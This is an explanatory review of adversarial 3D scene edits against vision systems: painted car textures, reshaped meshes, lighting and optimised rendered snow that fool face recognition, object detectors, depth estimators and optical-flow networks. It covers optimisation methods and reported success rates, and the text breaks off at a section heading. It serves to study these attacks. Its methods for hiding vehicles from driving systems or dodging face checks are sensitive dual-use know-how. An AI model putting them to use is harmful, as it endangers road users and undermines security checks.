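# Adversarial scene edits against facial recognition, object detection, optical flow and depth estimation

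## The four vision systems and the kinds of test

An adversarial scene edit is a change to a 3D scene that causes a computer vision system to make an error. Examples include repainting a car, reshaping an object, adding falling snow or altering a face. Since 2019, researchers have searched for such edits with differentiable renderers, which turn a 3D scene into an image and compute how each pixel would change if the scene changed. Their targets include facial recognition, object detection, optical flow (the estimation of motion between video frames) and depth estimation.

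Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, 3D-printed a sedan at 1:30 scale, covered it with a pattern they had optimised beforehand, and took 300 pairs of photographs with two phones. Software that estimates distance by comparing the two views produced a depth map in which a plain version of the car had a clear outline. It gave the patterned car much the same distance as the background, so the car blended in.

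A scene edit changes the scene rather than the photograph, unlike the older kind of attack, which adds faint noise to the pixels of a finished image. Pixel noise rarely works outside the computer. In *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) attribute this to its sensitivity to printing, weather and changes of viewpoint.

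A flat patch pasted into an image does not behave like a real sticker. Yuan and Zhang (2026) point out in *AdvScene* that a pasted patch can still appear front-on where a real one would be slanted, partly hidden or too small to matter. In close, oblique views, their tests with pasted patches predicted high success where the physical patch almost never worked. Earlier attacks on stereo cameras also shifted the patch sideways between the left and right images but ignored the slightly different angles. The patch becomes a scene edit, though a small one, once somebody prints it and sticks it on a real car. Zhao and Zheng's textures cover the whole body of the car so that some of the pattern faces the camera from any side.

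### What the systems do and how they fail

A face recognition system compares two face images and produces a similarity score. It declares a match if the score reaches a threshold the operator has set. One-to-one verification checks a person against the identity they claim, while one-to-many search compares a face with everyone enrolled. The *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), examined one-to-many search for airport transit.

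Two error rates describe the ordinary mistakes, as Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* explains. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that the system rejects:

FNMR(T) = (same-person comparisons scoring below T) ÷ (all same-person comparisons)

where T is the threshold. The false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that it accepts. An attacker tries to cause one of these errors on purpose. Impersonation means lifting the score against a chosen other person above T, and dodging means pushing the score against oneself below it. A stricter threshold makes impersonation harder and dodging easier, so a success figure means little unless the paper also gives the threshold. Nor is the margin always comfortable without an attacker. NIST (2019) found that in at least 5% of images a search often put the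 right person first, but with a score so weak that true and false matches looked alike and a human had to decide.

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "car" or "person" and a confidence value. Driving software uses detectors to find other road users, and surveillance systems use them to find people. Hull, Kira and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks Using Differentiable Rendering*, count several errors as misdetection: a missing box, a badly placed box, duplicate boxes for one object, or a box around background. Software normally discards boxes with low confidence, so an attack may only need to lower the confidence.

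The usual test of a detection is how much the predicted box overlaps the true box, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), a test of printed shirts and trousers, counts an attack as successful if no "person" box has an overlap above 0.5. A detector that labels the wearer as a person but draws a box with too little overlap fails under this rule, which seems harsh if the system only has to detect that somebody is there.

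Optical flow models take two successive video frames and return, for every pixel, an estimate of how far it moved sideways and up or down. Software can use this to follow moving things or to judge a vehicle's own movement. The standard error is the end-point error, the distance in pixels between the estimated motion (u, v) and the reference motion (u\*, v\*):

end-point error = √((u − u\*)² + (v − v\*)²)

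If a point moved 3 pixels to the right and the model predicts 4 pixels downwards, the error is 5 pixels. Papers usually average this error over the image, so a slight error everywhere can produce the same average as a large error on one pedestrian. The error measures how wrong the model is when it is calculated against the true motion. Some papers calculate it against the model's own output before the edit, in which case it measures how far the edit moved that output, which may already have been wrong.

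Depth models return a distance for every pixel, and driving and robot navigation both use them. A monocular model has only one image and must infer distance from what it learned in training. Car makers like this because a camera costs less than a laser scanner. A stereo model has two images from cameras a known distance apart and finds the same point in both. The horizontal shift of that point is its disparity, and geometry does the rest:

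distance = focal length × camera separation ÷ disparity

With a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, a car 10 metres away shifts by 35 pixels between the two images, and a wall 35 metres away shifts by 10. Hiding the car by making it appear as far away as the wall is harder than fooling one camera, because the texture must make the software match points 10 pixels apart when the correct matches are 35 pixels apart, using a pattern that both cameras see.

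If a depth model places a car too far away, the vehicle behind may not brake, and if it places the car too near, the vehicle may brake unnecessarily. Zheng and colleagues report the mean error in metres and the share of the car's pixels whose error exceeds a threshold of 10. Zhao and colleagues use a "hiding error", the share of the car's pixels whose estimated depth still differs clearly from the background beside it. This measure is easy to misread, because a low value means the attack succeeded.

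### Attacker knowledge and success rates

How much an attack proves depends a good deal on what the attacker knew. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. NIST concedes that this is a very strong assumption, but defends such tests as a way to learn how well a system withstands the worst case.

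A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about a system's internals but may be able to send it inputs and read its answers. Some systems return a score, which the attacker can use to check whether the last change helped, while others return only the final decision. NIST reports that recent methods often need fewer than 1,000 queries. That many queries are easy to make with image files, but with a real car each one could require another paint job. This is presumably one reason why people who work with physical objects often rely on transfer, which means building the edit against a model they can inspect and then trying it on the target model. Many papers also call this black-box, but success on a second published model is weaker evidence than the term implies, since academic models often share training data and design, and a company's product may share neither.

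*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) divides attacks by aim into targeted ones, which need one particular wrong answer, and untargeted ones, which succeed with any wrong answer. Impersonation is targeted and dodging is untargeted, so their success rates do not belong in one ranking.

The attack success rate itself looks simple. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, gives it as the number of successful adversarial examples divided by the number tried. The trouble is that vision systems also fail on ordinary pictures. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar image recognition, deals with this by counting only inputs that the model gets right without the attack:

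success rate = (right without the edit and wrong with it) ÷ (right without the edit)

Suppose a detector misses a plain car in 20 of 100 photographs and the painted car in 60 of the 100 matching ones. The simple formula gives 60%. If those 60 misses include the original 20, the stricter formula gives 40 out of 80, or 50%. The unedited baseline is the error rate on the same scene without the edit, and a paper that omits it has not shown how much of the failure the edit caused.

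With the pattern on, 7% to 10% of the printed car's pixels stood out from the background, compared with 40% to 56% for the plain car. The plain car scored well below 100% because the lower part of any car is about as far away as the road beside it, so much of the car blends in anyway. The drop is still large, but smaller than the 7% to 10% figure alone would suggest.

A second useful control is the same object in a random pattern. In simulator tests by Zheng and colleagues, the mean error of one widely used monocular depth model was 1.25 metres for a normal car, 3.07 for a car in random colours and 12.75 for a car with the optimised texture. Random colours alone raised the error, but most of the increase came from the optimisation.

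What counts as a trial also varies between papers. It can be a photograph, a rendered frame or a whole drive; Zhao and colleagues, for instance, report the share of simulated drives that end in a collision. A 90 per cent success rate means something very different for frames than for drives, because a car that misses an obstacle in most frames might still stop if it detects the obstacle in a few.

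### Six kinds of test

The cheapest test uses only rendered images. It can show, over thousands of controlled views, that a model errs on renderings of the edited scene, but not that a real camera would record the same thing.

A driving simulator adds traffic, weather and a moving vehicle. It can show whether a wrong reading lasts long enough to affect steering or braking, but its streets and materials may not match any real place. Most of the work here uses CARLA, a free simulator that draws towns and cars with a game engine. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) transferred a vehicle camouflage from CARLA to a 1:18 scale car and got success rates of 65.71% to 72.76% across three groups of models. These rates were lower than in simulation, which the paper attributes mainly to CARLA scenes that did not precisely reproduce the physical test locations.

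A printed scale model can show that an edit still works when printed and photographed in real light, but not that a full-size version would work at road distances. A 1:30 car at 40 centimetres fills as much of the picture as a real one at 12 metres, but the air between camera and car, the gloss of the paint and the print resolution do not scale in proportion. Small prints can also make an edit look less effective than it would be at full size. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested altered traffic signs on A4 paper and reached close to 80% success with white-box access, though the rate fell as the camera moved back. Since the prints were much smaller than real signs, some of that decline may come from the paper size.

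A test with a full-size object has the right size, material and distance, so it can show that the edit works on the real thing, but it shows little beyond the few places, people and angles the researchers had time to test. The clothing study had two actors, both between 178 and 188 centimetres tall. Yuan and Zhang point out that each photograph records a single pose, distance and light, and that repeating a road test under enough conditions to map where an edit works is slow and often unsafe.

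A test on a commercial product can show whether an edit gets past everything the maker has built in, including thresholds, tracking over time and other sensors, but it usually can't show why the edit worked or whether the next software update will stop it. The review *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) argues for testing the whole surveillance pipeline. A detector may lose a person for one frame while the full system still tracks them.

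Finally, recorded incidents can show that somebody outside a laboratory has tried an attack, but not how often it succeeds, since frauds that go unnoticed aren't recorded. In these incidents, attackers seem to use easy methods rather than optimised edits, at least while the easy methods work. According to NIST, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, by people who wore masks, used deepfakes or showed pictures and videos of others. A later suspect in a US$2.5 million unemployment fraud used wigs. In the related field of phishing detection, an analysis of 100 web pages that had confused a commercial detector found cropping, masking and blurring, but no optimisation.

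### How uneven the research is

The published attacks cluster heavily. Hull, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RenderBender*, a survey for the AI conference IJCAI, reviewed 28 works and classed 24 of them as attacks. Of these, 17 sought missed or faulty detections. One sought errors in motion and one sought errors in depth. Face recognition has no heading of its own among the goals and presumably falls under misclassification, which 18 works pursued. (A paper can have several goals, so the counts overlap.)

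| What the attack changes | Works |
|---|---|
| Texture | 15 |
| Geometry | 7 |
| Pose or position | 5 |
| Lighting | 2 |
| Camera | 1 |

Texture edits are the most common, which *RenderBender* attributes to the field's beginnings in flat images. It attributes the neglect of lighting to a lack of tools that control light realistically across a scene. Many of the targets are cars.

These figures are only rough proportions. The 24 "attacks" include two general papers on machine learning security from 2016, although the survey dates the first attacks with differentiable rendering to 2019, and a 2019 work described in its title as a review. The survey also covers only differentiable rendering, so it leaves out edits found by repeated queries or designed as flat stickers. The proportions are broadly similar in the survey by Wei and colleagues, which covers physical attacks of every sort. Of the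 46 methods in its main table, 19 attack detectors of vehicles, people or signs, five attack face recognition, one attacks optical flow, and one attacks depth estimation.

Both surveys are now somewhat out of date. *RenderBender* includes only one depth attack, the monocular one by Zheng and colleagues. The stereo attack on the printed car, which targets two-camera depth estimation, appeared later.

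## How a scene is optimised to mislead a model

With a differentiable renderer, software can calculate in a single pass how a detector's output would respond to a small change in each colour value of a virtual car's texture. A texture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million of these values, so it would take far too long to test them one by one and keep any change that lowers the detector's confidence.

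### The optimisation loop

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, write the renderer and the vision model as one function:

Z = f(r(X))

X stands for the scene parameters, such as the corner positions of a mesh or the strength of a lamp. The renderer r turns them into an image, and the model f turns the image into an output Z, such as a confidence value for each kind of object. The attacker chooses a loss, a number that falls as the output gets closer to the error they want. In an untargeted attack, the loss can be the model's confidence in the correct label.

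The optimisation is much like training a neural network, except that the network stays fixed and the scene changes. The software works backwards from the loss to the pixels, then to the scene parameters, to calculate how each parameter affects the loss. It changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, renders the scene again and repeats until the model makes the intended error or the permitted steps run out. Many attacks also limit how far the scene can move from the original. *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a projected step, which returns the parameters to the nearest permitted values whenever an update exceeds the limit.

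A toy example shows one turn of the loop. A car has two patches of paint, one on the bonnet and one on the door. Their reflectances (the share of light each sends back) are a1 for the bonnet and a2 for the door, and the light has strength L, so the camera records brightnesses of a1·L and a2·L. Suppose the detector combines them into a raw score, or logit:

logit = 4·a1·L − 3·a2·L

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−logit))

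With both reflectances at 0.5 and L = 1, the logit is 0.5 and the confidence is 0.62. The gradient of the logit is 4L for the bonnet and −3L for the door, so darkening the bonnet and lightening the door both lower the logit. Changing each reflectance by 0.1, to a1 = 0.4 for the bonnet and a2 = 0.6 for the door, reduces the confidence to 0.45. In half the light (L = 0.5), the same repainting reduces the confidence from 0.56 to 0.475. Software that discards boxes below 0.5 would miss the repainted car in both lights.

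If the camera moves to where it can't see the door, the second term disappears and, at L = 1, the confidence returns to 0.83. The edit still lowers the score, since the unedited car would score 0.88 from there, but no bonnet paint could take it below the threshold. Even perfectly black paint would only bring it down to 0.5. This is a crude version of the problem that Yuan and Zhang's patches had at oblique angles.

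A real detector's response to a pixel depends on all the other pixels, so the gradient is reliable only near the current scene. The software therefore has to take small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

### Gradients for shape, paint and light

Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, derived these gradients for a mesh and used them against image classifiers, which give a whole picture one label. Their loss C has two parts. Cross-entropy is a standard measure that is low when a classifier gives a label high confidence. C is the cross-entropy of the label the attacker wants minus the cross-entropy of the correct one, so reducing C makes the wrong label more likely and the right one less likely. (For an untargeted attack they drop the wanted label.) The update for shape is

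V ← V − γ · (∂C/∂I) · (∂I/∂N) · (∂N/∂V)

where V is the positions of the mesh's corners, or vertices, and γ is the step size. The three factors form the chain from loss to shape. ∂C/∂I is the change in the loss for a change in each pixel of the image I, which comes from the classifier. ∂I/∂N is the change in the pixels when the surface normals N (the directions the triangles face) change, because a triangle turned towards the light looks brighter. ∂N/∂V is the change in those directions when a vertex moves.

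The last factor depends heavily on the size of the triangles. Pushing one corner straight out of the surface tilts the triangle by an angle, in radians, roughly equal to the distance moved divided by the triangle's height. A push of 1 millimetre tilts a triangle 10 centimetres high by about half a degree, but one that is 1 centimetre high by nearly six degrees. Small movements can therefore change the shading a lot on a fine mesh. Liu and colleagues subdivided their meshes to more than 10,000 vertices before the attack, to give the optimiser more vertices to move.

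The chain for paint is shorter. On a matte surface, the brightness of a pixel is the reflectance ρ times the light F that falls on the surface, so ∂I/∂ρ is just F:

ρ ← ρ − γ · (∂C/∂I) · F

Paint in strong light gets a large update, and paint that faces away from the light gets almost none. In the toy example, F is L, so L appears in both gradients.

Light has its own version:

U ← U − γ · (∂C/∂I) · (∂I/∂U)

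Here U describes the light from every direction as a sum of smooth patterns called spherical harmonics, with 49 coefficients for each colour channel. The smoothness rules out many unrealistic lights, such as a sky covered in tiny bright dots. When Liu and colleagues allowed only light from a natural sky, three parameters remained (the haziness of the air and two angles for the sun). Successful edits were then harder to find but still existed.

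When 5,000 edits made for one classifier were tested on four others, the lighting edits worked in 43.5% to 81.2% of cases and the shape edits in 40.1% to 71.1%. In a test with 500 views that the classifier had got right before the attack, edits optimised on five views succeeded on unseen views 64.2% of the time for lighting but only 3.6% for shape. A mesh that fools a classifier from the angle shown in the figure may well fail to fool it from a nearby angle.

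These gradients also come from a simplified renderer, which assumes matte surfaces, distant lights and light that bounces only once, and leaves out cast shadows. A glossy car in a street breaks several of these assumptions.

Gradients can also miss the effect of moving an object's outline. *Differentiable Rendering* (Kato, Beker and colleagues, 2020) explains that a mesh renderer first selects the nearest triangle at each pixel and then calculates the pixel's colour. The colour calculation has ordinary gradients, but the selection is all or nothing. If a white triangle covers a black one at some pixel, moving the white triangle's corner slightly leaves the pixel white, so the gradient is zero even though a larger movement would uncover the black triangle.

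Liu and colleagues ignore such changes and rely on shading. Other renderers approximate the missing gradient. OpenDR estimates it from neighbouring pixels, while Soft Rasterizer lets several triangles contribute to each pixel, which blurs the picture. When Kato and colleagues wrote, methods that simulate light more fully could take from a few seconds to tens of seconds to compute the gradients for one image. Because of these shortcuts, an edit may exploit a quirk of the renderer as well as a weakness of the model. As a partial check, Hull and colleagues' survey describes loading the finished object into a different renderer, such as Blender or a game engine, and attacking the model again from there.

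### Meshes, neural radiance fields and Gaussian splats

A mesh suits an attacker who wants to make a physical object. Its shape, texture and position are separate from the lighting and the camera, so the optimiser can change only the texture, which is a flat image that the attacker can print. However, someone has to model the object, such as a car, and its surroundings, and the rendered scene often looks like a computer game.

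A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a neural network that takes a position and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. Its realism comes from the photographs it is trained on. The optimiser can adjust the network, or it can leave the scene unchanged and search for a camera position that causes an error. But the network has no separate entry for a detail such as the paint on one door, and shape, colour and lighting may be mixed together in its weights. According to Hull and colleagues' survey, one attack addresses this by extracting a mesh from the NeRF, and another trains a NeRF with separate controls for shape and texture. NeRFs also render slowly, which slows the optimisation because it needs a new image at every step.

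3D Gaussian splatting is faster and gives the optimiser many properties to change. Each blob has a centre, a size, a rotation, a transparency and a colour, and the colour can vary with the viewing direction. In their splat paper, Hull and colleagues show a blob on a car that turns from green to grey as the camera moves from the side to overhead. Colour that varies with the viewing direction is useful for reproducing reflections but awkward for an attacker, since ordinary paint doesn't change colour this way.

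Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, found that attacks on ordinary splats exploit the splats' ability to show different colours from different angles. The optimiser produces one pattern for the front view and another for the side, and nobody can print both on the same door. Ordinary splats also store the light of the original photographs as part of their colour, so an attacker can't test the pattern under different lighting, such as at dusk. Lou and colleagues give each splat a surface colour, a roughness, a metallic value and a normal, and calculate the lighting separately. They do this only for the car, and use an image-translation model to alter the background to match.

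### One edit for many views

An edit optimised for one picture tends to fail in the next. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the usual remedy, expectation over transformation. They choose the edited texture x′ that maximises

E over t from T [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖ ]

where x is the original texture and y is the wrong label the attacker wants. Each t is a transformation that renders the object at a random angle and distance and in random light, and T is the range of conditions from which the software draws them. E means the average over those draws. The first term rewards confidence in the wrong label. The second penalises visible change, measured in LAB, a colour scale on which distances roughly match the differences people perceive, and λ sets how much this matters.

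Nobody can calculate the average over every possible view, so Athalye and colleagues used 40 renderings at each step and reused up to 80% of them in the next to save time. For a fixed pose, the rendering is Mx + b, where x is the texture, the matrix M records which texture pixels contribute to each image pixel, and b is the background. This is easy to differentiate, but the software must recompute M and b for each new pose.

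For objects they meant to print, they also multiplied the brightness by anything from 0.5 to 2, shifted each colour channel to imitate printer errors and added camera noise. Their best-known result is a 3D-printed turtle. In 100 photographs from different sides, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, a turtle in 2 and something else in 16. It labelled an ordinary printed turtle correctly every time. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was less effective. The classifier labelled it an espresso in 59 photographs, a baseball in 10 and something else in 31. These were white-box attacks on a classifier, and the photographer chose the viewpoints by walking around the objects. They still showed that one fixed texture could mislead a classifier from many sides.

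The method's limited guarantee applies only within T. In these tests, the camera distance varied only from 2.5 to 3 units, a range that a car approaching a parked vehicle would cross almost immediately. Attackers can widen the range, but Athalye and colleagues found that wider ranges generally need more visible edits.

An average can also hide failures. Across the two lights in the toy example, the edit lowers the mean confidence from 0.59 to 0.46. If the attacker includes the view without the door, the edit still lowers the mean, from 0.69 to 0.59, even though the detector easily finds the car whenever the door is out of sight. Lou and colleagues argue that vehicle camouflage has many such failures because most methods minimise the average over camera angles, distances and lights. Their method searches for the conditions in which the camouflage works worst and focuses more on those. That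 seems the right priority for an attack on a driving system, because the system may need only a few correct frames to stop the car.

### Penalties for smoothness, printing and shape

Without further limits, an optimiser can produce speckled textures in colours no printer can match, or meshes whose surfaces pass through each other. Attackers discourage this by adding penalties to the loss, each with a weight they choose. Hull and colleagues list the common penalties in their survey.

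Total variation measures how much neighbouring texture pixels differ:

TV(x) = Σ √((x[i, j+1] − x[i, j])² + (x[i+1, j] − x[i, j])²)

Total variation is zero for a plain texture and high for speckle. The two patches in the toy example start out equal, and the original edit leaves them 0.2 apart. Suppose the attacker may change each reflectance by at most 0.1 and minimises the sum of the confidence in full light and the total variation. The original edit takes 0.17 off the confidence but adds 0.2 in penalty, so it raises the sum. Darkening both patches to 0.4 adds no penalty, but it only lowers the confidence to 0.60, and the detector still finds the car. If the penalty's weight is halved, the original edit becomes the best choice, and the confidence falls to 0.45, which is low enough for the detector to miss the car.

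The non-printability score compares a texture colour c with every colour p that the printer can produce:

NPS(c) = product of |c − p| over all printable colours p

If a printer could produce only the grey levels 0.3 and 0.6, the door at 0.6 would score zero, while the bonnet at 0.4 would score 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. When the list of printable colours is long, the product can be tiny even if c is not close to any of them. For example, thirty colours that are each 0.5 away from c give a score of about one billionth. Athalye and colleagues did not use the score and instead treated colour errors as one more random transformation. This suited their printer, whose colours varied from one print to the next.

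For shape, a common penalty is Laplacian smoothing:

Σ ‖Δv − Δw‖², summed over each vertex v and its neighbours w

Δv is how far vertex v has moved. The smoothing penalty is zero for a vertex that moves together with its neighbours, so a broad bulge adds little to the penalty, but a single spike adds a lot. Another penalty, the Chamfer distance, averages the squared distance from each point taken from the edited and original shapes to the nearest point on the other shape. It keeps the whole object close to the original, whereas smoothing alone would allow it to swell.

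The penalties only steer the search away from the most obviously impossible results, so an object with low penalties may still be impossible to make. For example, a 3D printer needs a watertight mesh, and the non-printability score evaluates colours one at a time and ignores gloss.

### Why scene edits are harder to find than pixel noise

Zeng and colleagues measured how much less effective an attack is when it changes the scene instead of changing the pixels directly. They rendered objects from ShapeNet, a library of 3D models, and attacked two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-34, with full access to both. The test set had 233 images that both classifiers labelled correctly before the attack. An attack succeeded if it produced any wrong label within 120 steps without changing any pixel by more than 18 on a scale of 0 to 255. The last two columns of the table give the average size of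 the pixel changes, in thousandths of the full brightness range.

| What the attack changed | Success, AlexNet | Success, ResNet-34 | Pixel change, AlexNet | Pixel change, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels directly | 100% | 99.57% | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Surface normals | 89.27% | 88.41% | 10.8 | 9.3 |
| Lighting | 29.61% | 14.16% | 25.8 | 29.3 |
| Material | 18.88% | 3.43% | 25.8 | 55.2 |
| Normals, lighting and material together | 94.42% | 94.85% | 18.1 | 16.4 |

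When the optimiser could change all three kinds of parameter, the scene attack succeeded nearly as often as the pixel attack but changed the picture about three times as much. Most of that success probably came from the normals. Zeng and colleagues store one normal for each pixel and let the optimiser change each separately, so normals are the scene parameter most like pixels. The method does not require the altered normals to form a surface that somebody could build. Moving vertices, as Liu and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

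Zeng and colleagues also worked in reverse, taking successful pixel attacks on AlexNet and searching for normals, lighting and material that would render to the same attacked image. None of the six optimiser settings they tried reduced the difference between the rendered and attacked images by much. AlexNet gave the rendered image the false label in only 8 cases and the correct label in the vast majority.

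Most scene parameters affect many pixels at once. In the toy example, a pixel attack can darken the bonnet and lighten the door independently, but someone who controls only the lamp has to scale both by the same amount. The unedited car has a logit of 0.5·L, which stays above zero in any light, so dimming the lamp can never push the confidence below 0.5. An optimiser with few parameters often has this problem, because a change that helps the attack in one part of the picture harms it in another.

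Zeng and colleagues call their rendering model imperfect, and a better renderer or optimiser might have reproduced more of the attacks. More importantly, they did not let the optimiser repaint the object point by point. They acknowledge that pixel noise is equivalent to changing the surface colour at every pixel, so the 8 cases are weak evidence against texture edits. This equivalence may be another reason researchers favour texture.

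A second experiment used Blender, which produces better pictures but no gradients, so the software estimated each gradient by nudging a parameter up and down and rendering both versions. By changing 14 parameters for lighting, colour, position and rotation, it fooled AlexNet in 14 of 102 cases and ResNet-34 in 6. Pixel attacks succeeded in 99 and 102 cases respectively. The first experiment's success rate was about 94%, but the two experiments used different renderers, parameters and search methods, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the drop.

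Scene edits can still be harmful. The low success rates come from a contest in which the attacker must keep the change almost invisible, but someone repainting a car doesn't have to. Without that restriction, errors can be easy to find. Hull and colleagues' survey cites *Strike (With) a Pose* (2019), which found that an image classifier mislabelled common objects in 97% of the space of possible poses. An attacker using pixel noise also needs a way to alter the image after the camera has taken it, whereas a painted car only has to be in front of the camera.

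Some evidence suggests that changes of this kind also matter in real photographs. Liu and colleagues took 500 test photographs of oranges under projected patterns of light. A classifier with ordinary training identified 4.6% of them. Adding 100 rendered images with random lighting to the training data raised this to 40.4%, and using adversarial lighting instead raised it to 65.8%. The photographs all show one kind of fruit in one laboratory, but rendered lighting that fooled a classifier was evidently close enough to real light to be useful for training.

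Based on their result, Zeng and colleagues suggest defending a model by estimating the scene behind a suspicious image, rendering it again and classifying the new image. Re-rendering would remove most pixel noise, but changes to shape or lighting would probably remain because the renderer can reproduce them.

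## Rendered snow, rain and fog against optical flow

An attack on optical flow has to work across two video frames. A snowflake in the first frame must reappear slightly lower in the second, at the right size and behind the right objects, or the result looks like noise instead of snow. Hull and colleagues counted only one attack on motion in their survey, and one group at the University of Stuttgart has done most of the work on rendered weather.

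### How flow networks match points

A flow network describes the surroundings of each point with a list of numbers, called features. Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, explain that most designs then have a correlation layer, which scores how similar the features of points in the first frame are to those of points in the second. Later layers turn the scores into a motion for every pixel. RAFT, a 2020 network on which several later ones build, scores all pairs of points and then refines its estimate over several rounds. Matching works well when a point has one clear match in the second frame, but badly on stripes, where many points look alike, and in snow, which covers a point in one frame and uncovers it in the next.

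In the earlier example of end-point error, the true motion was (3, 0) and the network's estimate was (0, 4), an error of 5 pixels. Suppose the network made that estimate in snow, and its estimate without snow was (3, 1). The snow then changed the output by √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 pixels. If the attacker's target was zero motion, the estimate is still 4 pixels from that target. Papers on flow attacks use all three distances. A strong attack makes the first two large and the third small, so it is easy to misread a table and mistake a strong attack for a weak one, or the reverse.

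### Snow that an optimiser can move

*Attacking Motion Estimation with Adversarial Snow* (Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, 2022) describes a differentiable renderer for snowfall. The renderer scatters flakes at random through the 3D space in front of the camera and gives each one a shape, a transparency, some blur and a size that shrinks with distance. It then makes the flakes fall and uses the camera's movement to calculate where each one appears in the second frame.

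A flake also has to disappear behind nearer objects. As with the overlapping triangles in a mesh renderer, an all-or-nothing rule would give the optimiser no gradient. Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn (2023), in *Distracting Downpour*, give the smooth rule they use instead:

visibility = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(β(d − D)))

Here d is the distance to the flake, D is the distance to whatever the camera sees at that pixel, and β sets how abruptly the flake vanishes. A flake at exactly the same distance as a wall is half visible. The attack computes gradients with β = 30, so a flake 0.1 units behind the wall is still about 5% visible and the optimiser gets a gradient for moving it forward. It renders the finished pictures with β = 250, which hides that flake completely.

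The optimisation loop then adjusts each flake's start position, end position and transparency, a total of 21,000 numbers for 3,000 flakes. The target is zero motion everywhere, and the loss is the average distance between the network's estimate and that target, plus a penalty for moving the flakes. The penalty is smaller for distant flakes, because the same movement covers fewer pixels at a distance.

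Schmalfuss and colleagues ran the 2022 attack on Sintel, an animated film that researchers use to test flow networks because it comes with exact depth and camera data. They had full access to three networks. The table gives the distance in pixels between the predicted flow and the zero-motion target when the attack used 3,000 flakes, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Network | Random snow | Snow optimised for this network | Snow optimised for another network |
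|---|---|---|---|
| SpyNet | 13.29 | 4.54 | 13.44 to 13.80 |
| FlowNet2 | 21.93 | 3.19 | 14.21 to 16.54 |
| GMA | 12.25 | 4.42 | 10.33 to 10.67 |

The optimised snow removed most of the motion the networks had predicted, even though the flakes were falling. Changing the flakes' positions had far more effect than changing their appearance. For GMA, optimising only the starting positions reduced the distance to 5.76, compared with 11.98 for transparency alone. The optimisation moved the flakes so little that the researchers could not tell the resulting pictures from ordinary random snow.

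Snow optimised against one network transferred weakly to others. It had some effect on FlowNet2 and GMA, but was slightly less effective than random snow against SpyNet. The researchers suggest that optimising over several pictures and networks at once would improve transfer.

### Random against optimised weather

The 2023 paper added colour and motion blur, which let the renderer produce rain, sparks and fog as well, and raised the number of networks to six. Schmalfuss and colleagues also changed the measure to how far the weather moved a network's output from its estimate on the clean frames, so a higher number means a stronger attack. The figures below are in pixels and come from the same Sintel frames, with 3,000 flakes. The last column shows PCFA, a strong attack that adds faint noise to the pixels.

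| Network | Random snow | Optimised snow | Pixel noise (PCFA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 11.95 | 16.83 | 11.77 |
| Robust FlowNetC | 10.29 | 16.28 | 13.82 |
| SpyNet | 6.75 | 9.94 | 7.83 |
| RAFT | 5.03 | 10.32 | 12.96 |
| GMA | 4.14 | 9.85 | 12.83 |
| FlowFormer | 3.27 | 7.10 | 14.68 |

Optimising the snowflakes moved the networks' outputs by a further 3.2 to 6.0 pixels, the difference between the two snow columns. This roughly doubled the effect on RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer, the three most accurate networks. For FlowNet2, random snow already produced 71% of the change that optimised snow did. Adding more random snow also increased the effect. With 4,000 random flakes, FlowNet2's output moved by 17.01 pixels, slightly more than with 3,000 optimised ones, and with 5,000 random flakes RAFT's moved by 9.81.

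Schmalfuss and colleagues point out that networks that had resisted pixel noise were especially vulnerable to weather, while the accurate networks most affected by noise were the least affected by weather. FlowFormer was the most affected network under noise but the least affected in snow, and FlowNet2 went from second least affected to most affected. They attribute this to accurate networks detecting individual flakes and confining the disturbance to them, whereas less accurate networks spread the flakes' motion over the surrounding picture.

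The reversal holds for FlowNet2 but is less clear for SpyNet, the network least affected by noise. Optimised snow moved SpyNet's output by about as much as RAFT's and GMA's. FlowNet2 also seems to be vulnerable to snow in general, since optimising the snow added 4.9 pixels for FlowNet2 and 5.3 for RAFT. The noise and snow columns are hard to compare directly because only the noise has to stay faint.

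The measure compares a network's output with its output on the clean frame, so it also counts correct changes, such as when the network correctly estimates the motion of a falling flake. The optimiser targeted zero motion rather than the largest possible change, so the results may understate how much it could change the output.

The researchers tested optimised versions of the other weather types on only 115 pairs of frames, so those results are less complete. On those pairs, optimised rain moved RAFT's output by 9.53 pixels, nearly as much as snow (11.20), but optimised fog moved it by only 0.92. Random fog moved it by 3.59 on the full set, so there is no sign that optimisation strengthened fog's effect.

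Random weather had a similar effect on the animated Sintel scenes and on KITTI, a set of street photographs taken from a moving car. On KITTI, rendered snow changed RAFT's output by 3.08 pixels and FlowNet2's by 8.32. The researchers conclude that their results largely carry over to real scenes. That is reasonable for random rendered snow on real streets, but they did not run the optimised attack on KITTI, and neither test used images filmed in real snow.

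### Training with ordinary snow

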